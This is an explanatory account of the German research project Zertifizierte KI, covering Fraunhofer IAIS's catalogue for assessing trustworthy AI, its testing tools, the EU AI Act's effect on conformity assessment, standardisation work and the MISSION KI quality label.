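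Zertifizierte KI was four months old when the catalogue came out, so most of the work on it must predate the project. In the foreword, Pinkwart says the institute had already used the catalogue in pilot assessments with companies, and he looks forward to continuing the work under the "new" flagship project. The catalogue's six dimensions come from the 2019 white paper. The English version has ten authors, all from Fraunhofer IAIS, Bonn's computer science department or both, and none from DIN, the BSI, Cologne or Aachen. The catalogue is therefore mainly a product of the work KI.NRW began in 2019, and the project used it as a starting point.

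The BSI had been the institute's partner for the catalogue in 2019, but in February 2021 it published its own criteria for cloud-based AI services. Poretschkin and colleagues write that these criteria do not specify the AI-specific requirements or explain how to check whether a system meets them. They present their catalogue as a complement to the BSI's criteria.

In an assessment under the catalogue, the examiner first rates the harm that a failure could do in each dimension as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further assessment. A system that predicts machine breakdowns, for example, needs no fairness test. Reliability can never be rated low, because a random generator could replace any application whose mistakes did not matter.

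One of the catalogue's examples of a fairness risk is software that decides which job applicants get an interview. The model learns from past decisions, so if the company used to favour men, the model may do the same. The developers first record that women may be disadvantaged and define what fair treatment means in this case. They then make that definition measurable, for example by choosing "equal opportunity" from the catalogue's list of 19 formal definitions of fairness. Here it means that the software should reject qualified women no more often than qualified men.

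Suppose the developers allow a gap of three percentage points. They test the software on applications that were not in its training data, and it rejects 30 of 200 qualified women and 20 of 200 qualified men. The rejection rates are 15 and 10 per cent, a gap of five points, so the software misses the target. The evidence is a test report that describes the data, explains why the developers chose it and gives the result. The developers can rebalance the training data or adjust the model's output and test again. They also have to document how they will monitor fairness once the software is in use.

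A system can miss a target and still pass the assessment. The examiner notes the gap and weighs it at the end against the results in the other dimensions, because some requirements conflict. Making a system fairer by one measure can make it less accurate, and publishing how it works can help attackers. The examiner may accept a small gap if such a conflict made it unavoidable.

The catalogue sets no pass marks, because a limit that suits one application would be too strict or too lenient for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which developers often rate with the BLEU score, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for doctors' letters. Nobody had agreed on such numbers for most other uses of AI, so the catalogue requires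 developers to choose their own and justify them.

This makes the catalogue flexible but limits how far it serves the project's main aim. Two makers of hiring software could choose different definitions of fairness, set different targets and both pass. Their assessments would follow the same steps, and an examiner could question their reasons, but a buyer could not tell which product was fairer.

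In February 2025 Fraunhofer IAIS called its own catalogue "a kind of gold standard" in Germany that many companies already used to test AI systems. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal for documenting AI systems in line with EU rules, describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI its authors knew of, but gives no evidence on how many companies use it. The paper adds that the catalogue's size can make it cumbersome. For example, a developer who only wants to know what to do about the data has to look through all six dimensions.

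### Tools for testing a model

An examiner who only reads the developer's documents depends on the developer's honesty and skill. In a white paper for the project from May 2023, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, Poretschkin and three co-authors therefore propose three depths of testing:

1. The examiner checks the documentation, for example with the catalogue.
2. Qualified examiners also run technical tests of their own.
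3. The developer also gives a formal, structured argument that all the AI risks are under control. Researchers had not yet worked out how to do this for every kind of model.

The paper proposes that the depth depend on the possible damage, as Heesen and colleagues did in 2020. The project's tools are used at the second level, which requires software.

At the Hannover Messe industrial fair in 2022, the project showed an early exhibit, the "uncertAInty explorer", which demonstrated how to estimate the uncertainty of an AI prediction in traffic scenes. A car's camera system might report four objects on the road when only two are real. If the system also estimates its uncertainty about each object, and the two false ones have high values, the software can filter them out. Poretschkin told Fraunhofer IAIS that such an estimate helps to decide how far to trust a result and when to switch to a fallback.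 The method works only if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that the system is wrong more often when it reports high uncertainty. If it reports low uncertainty for a false object, the software won't filter that object out.

The 2023 white paper presents six tools or methods, including uncertainty estimation:

| Tool or method | How it works | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AIBench | Compares models over repeated runs under the same conditions | Whether one model is really better or was just lucky |
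| ScrutinAI | Displays data and predictions so that an expert can explore them | Patterns in the errors, for instance in a model that analyses CT scans |
| Semantic testing | Splits the results by features that people understand | A car detector that does badly on one colour of car |
| Fuzzy testing | Alters test inputs at random and keeps those that cause errors or activate little-used parts of the model | Important cases missing from the test data |
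| Uncertainty estimation | Attaches a level of uncertainty to each prediction | Results that a person or backup system should check |
| RuleCreator | Searches tables of data for "if-then" rules that describe errors | Speech recognition that fails for men with a Frisian accent |

Most of these tools look for weaknesses that an average hides. A speech recogniser can correctly recognise 97 per cent of all sentences, for example, and still fail almost every time for a small group of speakers.

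The white paper also describes a common platform for the tools, which outside suppliers could add to. It would store each version of the model, the data and the test, so that a second examiner could repeat the first one's work exactly. This would make results more comparable than any single tool could, because results from different tools are hard to compare. The paper presents the platform as a concept and does not report that examiners were using it.

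The institute showed a tool for AI in factories and machinery at the 2024 fair. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) explains that testers first define exactly which inputs the system has to handle and describe them with meaningful parameters. For a camera that looks for scratches on metal parts, these could be scratch length, lighting and the amount of dirt on the lens. Testers can then work through the combinations systematically and might find that the camera misses short scratches in dim light. A random sample of photographs might contain too few such cases to reveal the problem.

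According to Poretschkin, many companies had come to the institute with a prototype they wanted to put into series production, and a larger rollout can expose faults that did not appear in the prototype. He said the institute had developed its tools in Zertifizierte KI "among other" projects, so the state's grant paid for only part of their development.

The inputs of a chatbot are much harder to define, because users can type anything. "Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models" (title translated), a project white paper, covers how to assess and safeguard applications built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers build on. It also explains how the particular risks of generative AI can affect the finished application. The 2021 catalogue needed this addition. Under it, developers are expected to examine their training data for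 bias or explain why they have not, but a company that rents a model from someone else usually cannot see that data. The catalogue also generally assumes that an application contains a single AI component, and it does not cover how several interact.

The institute has said much less about what its tests found. Pinkwart mentioned the pilot assessments in 2021, and Poretschkin mentioned the many later ones in 2025, but neither named a company or described a fault that a test had found. A few published cases, even anonymous ones, would have shown whether the method finds problems that a company's own developers miss, and what a test costs.

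### How the AI Act changed the need for tests

In April 2021, a few weeks after the project began, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Until then, the argument for certification had been that companies would volunteer for it to win their customers' trust. The draft required "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements.

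The catalogue appeared three months later and took the draft into account. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend it as a guide to the technical documentation the draft required, and state that it fully covers four points of the Commission's list and partly covers a fifth.

The draft act supported testing more than independent certification. As Baeva and colleagues pointed out in 2023, it would let the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, which does not count as certification. The final act kept this rule for most high-risk uses. Makers still need evidence, and the project's 2023 white paper argues that even a company's own tests must be reliable, repeatable and able to withstand an audit. The law therefore gives companies a reason to buy testing tools and advice, even if they never need an outside examiner.

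Baeva and colleagues also saw a problem with classifying systems by their intended use. An ordinary smartwatch is not a high-risk product, but it could become one if doctors used its data to diagnose patients. They recommend voluntary certificates for products outside the high-risk group, because people want those products to be reliable and safe too.

The act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, four months before the end of the project's extended term. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the necessary standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

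### From project results to standards

The AI Act describes its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised European standards. The 2023 white paper reports that the Commission had asked the European standards organisations to write these standards, including one on how to carry out conformity assessments. This gave DIN's part of the project a clear goal, since a method included in a European standard could influence tests across the EU.

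Fraunhofer IAIS said in February 2025 that the catalogue had found its way into international standardisation. On its project page, DIN says only that relevant results "will be transferred" to suitable European and international activities. Neither names a document, so nobody outside the committees can compare the catalogue with the standard to see what the committee adopted. The institute's wording could mean that a standard contains parts of the catalogue or that a committee merely discussed it.

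The second edition of the German standardisation roadmap, to which two of the project's philosophers contributed, is a definite result. The roadmap sets out which standards AI needs, but an examiner cannot certify a product against it. Fraunhofer IAIS also followed the international committee's work closely. In October 2021 it announced a study of management systems for AI, the rules and responsibilities by which a company controls its use of the technology (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2021). The study discusses the committee's activities, but this does not show that the institute contributed to them.

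In May 2023, more than two years into the project, its white paper was still calling for standards that set out test criteria. It also called for common interfaces between testing tools and for rules on which tools examiners may use for high-risk systems. Such rules matter because a faulty testing tool may give the wrong result for every product it checks.

### Testing services and MISSION KI

The clearest commercial result is Poretschkin's new department, "AI Assurance and Assessments", which Fraunhofer IAIS announced in February 2025. Its intended clients are medium-sized and large companies, public authorities, and the testing and certification industry. The institute hopes to sell its methods both to organisations that could one day issue certificates and to the companies that would need them. *AI Trustworthiness Check*, a flyer for one of the institute's services, advertises an examination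 of an application in all the relevant "fields of action", a term used in the 2019 white paper.

The department's existence shows that the institute expects steady demand. The institute's announcement gives no prices, income or number of clients, so it is unclear whether the tests pay for themselves. The institute attributes the department's expertise to Zertifizierte KI, another project called KI-Absicherung, and years of earlier research.

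The catalogue is also reused in MISSION KI, a federal initiative that Volker Wissing, then the minister for digital affairs, presented in Mainz in November 2023. The national academy of engineering, acatech, runs the initiative. One of its aims is a voluntary quality label for AI, which Fraunhofer IAIS is working on with PwC Germany, the TÜV AI Lab, the engineering association VDE and two specialists in AI testing, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) puts the federal funding at 32 million euros, which also pays for two AI centres, data sharing and support for start-ups.

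Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) describes the catalogue as one basis for developing the quality label. The label is meant to be most useful for AI outside the high-risk group, for which the planned law required little more than transparency. By 2025, the institute reported that MISSION KI built on the catalogue and continued its work.

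This is better evidence of the catalogue's standing than the phrase "gold standard", because professional product-testing organisations are working with it. It is still not an independent endorsement, since Fraunhofer IAIS is one of the partners. The initiative also revives the idea of a quality seal, which KI.NRW had wanted in 2019, this time at federal level and with several testing organisations.

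### Success without a certificate

Neither DIN's project page nor the institute's 2025 account of its achievements mentions a certificate issued under a scheme from Zertifizierte KI. Baeva and colleagues write that a credible scheme would need minimum requirements for each kind of use, accredited and independent testing organisations, trained examiners, test data and validated tools. The project worked on the criteria and the tools, but it could not accredit anyone, and the minimum requirements depend on agreement well beyond the consortium.

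The partners judge the project by other results. DIN cites comparable assessments, contributions to standards and services that companies can buy. It also expects users and consumers to trust AI more once someone can verify its properties, although DIN's page gives no measurements of trust. Fraunhofer IAIS points to the companies that use the catalogue and says that businesses around the world already benefit from the project's results. In 2022 Poretschkin said a main focus of the research was methods and tools for independently judging the quality of AI systems.

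Judging a research project this way is reasonable, since tests have to exist before anyone can certify with them. But the state had also asked for a certification process, which the ministry still listed among the project's intended results in July 2025. The catalogue is not yet such a process, because it leaves the developer to set the pass marks.
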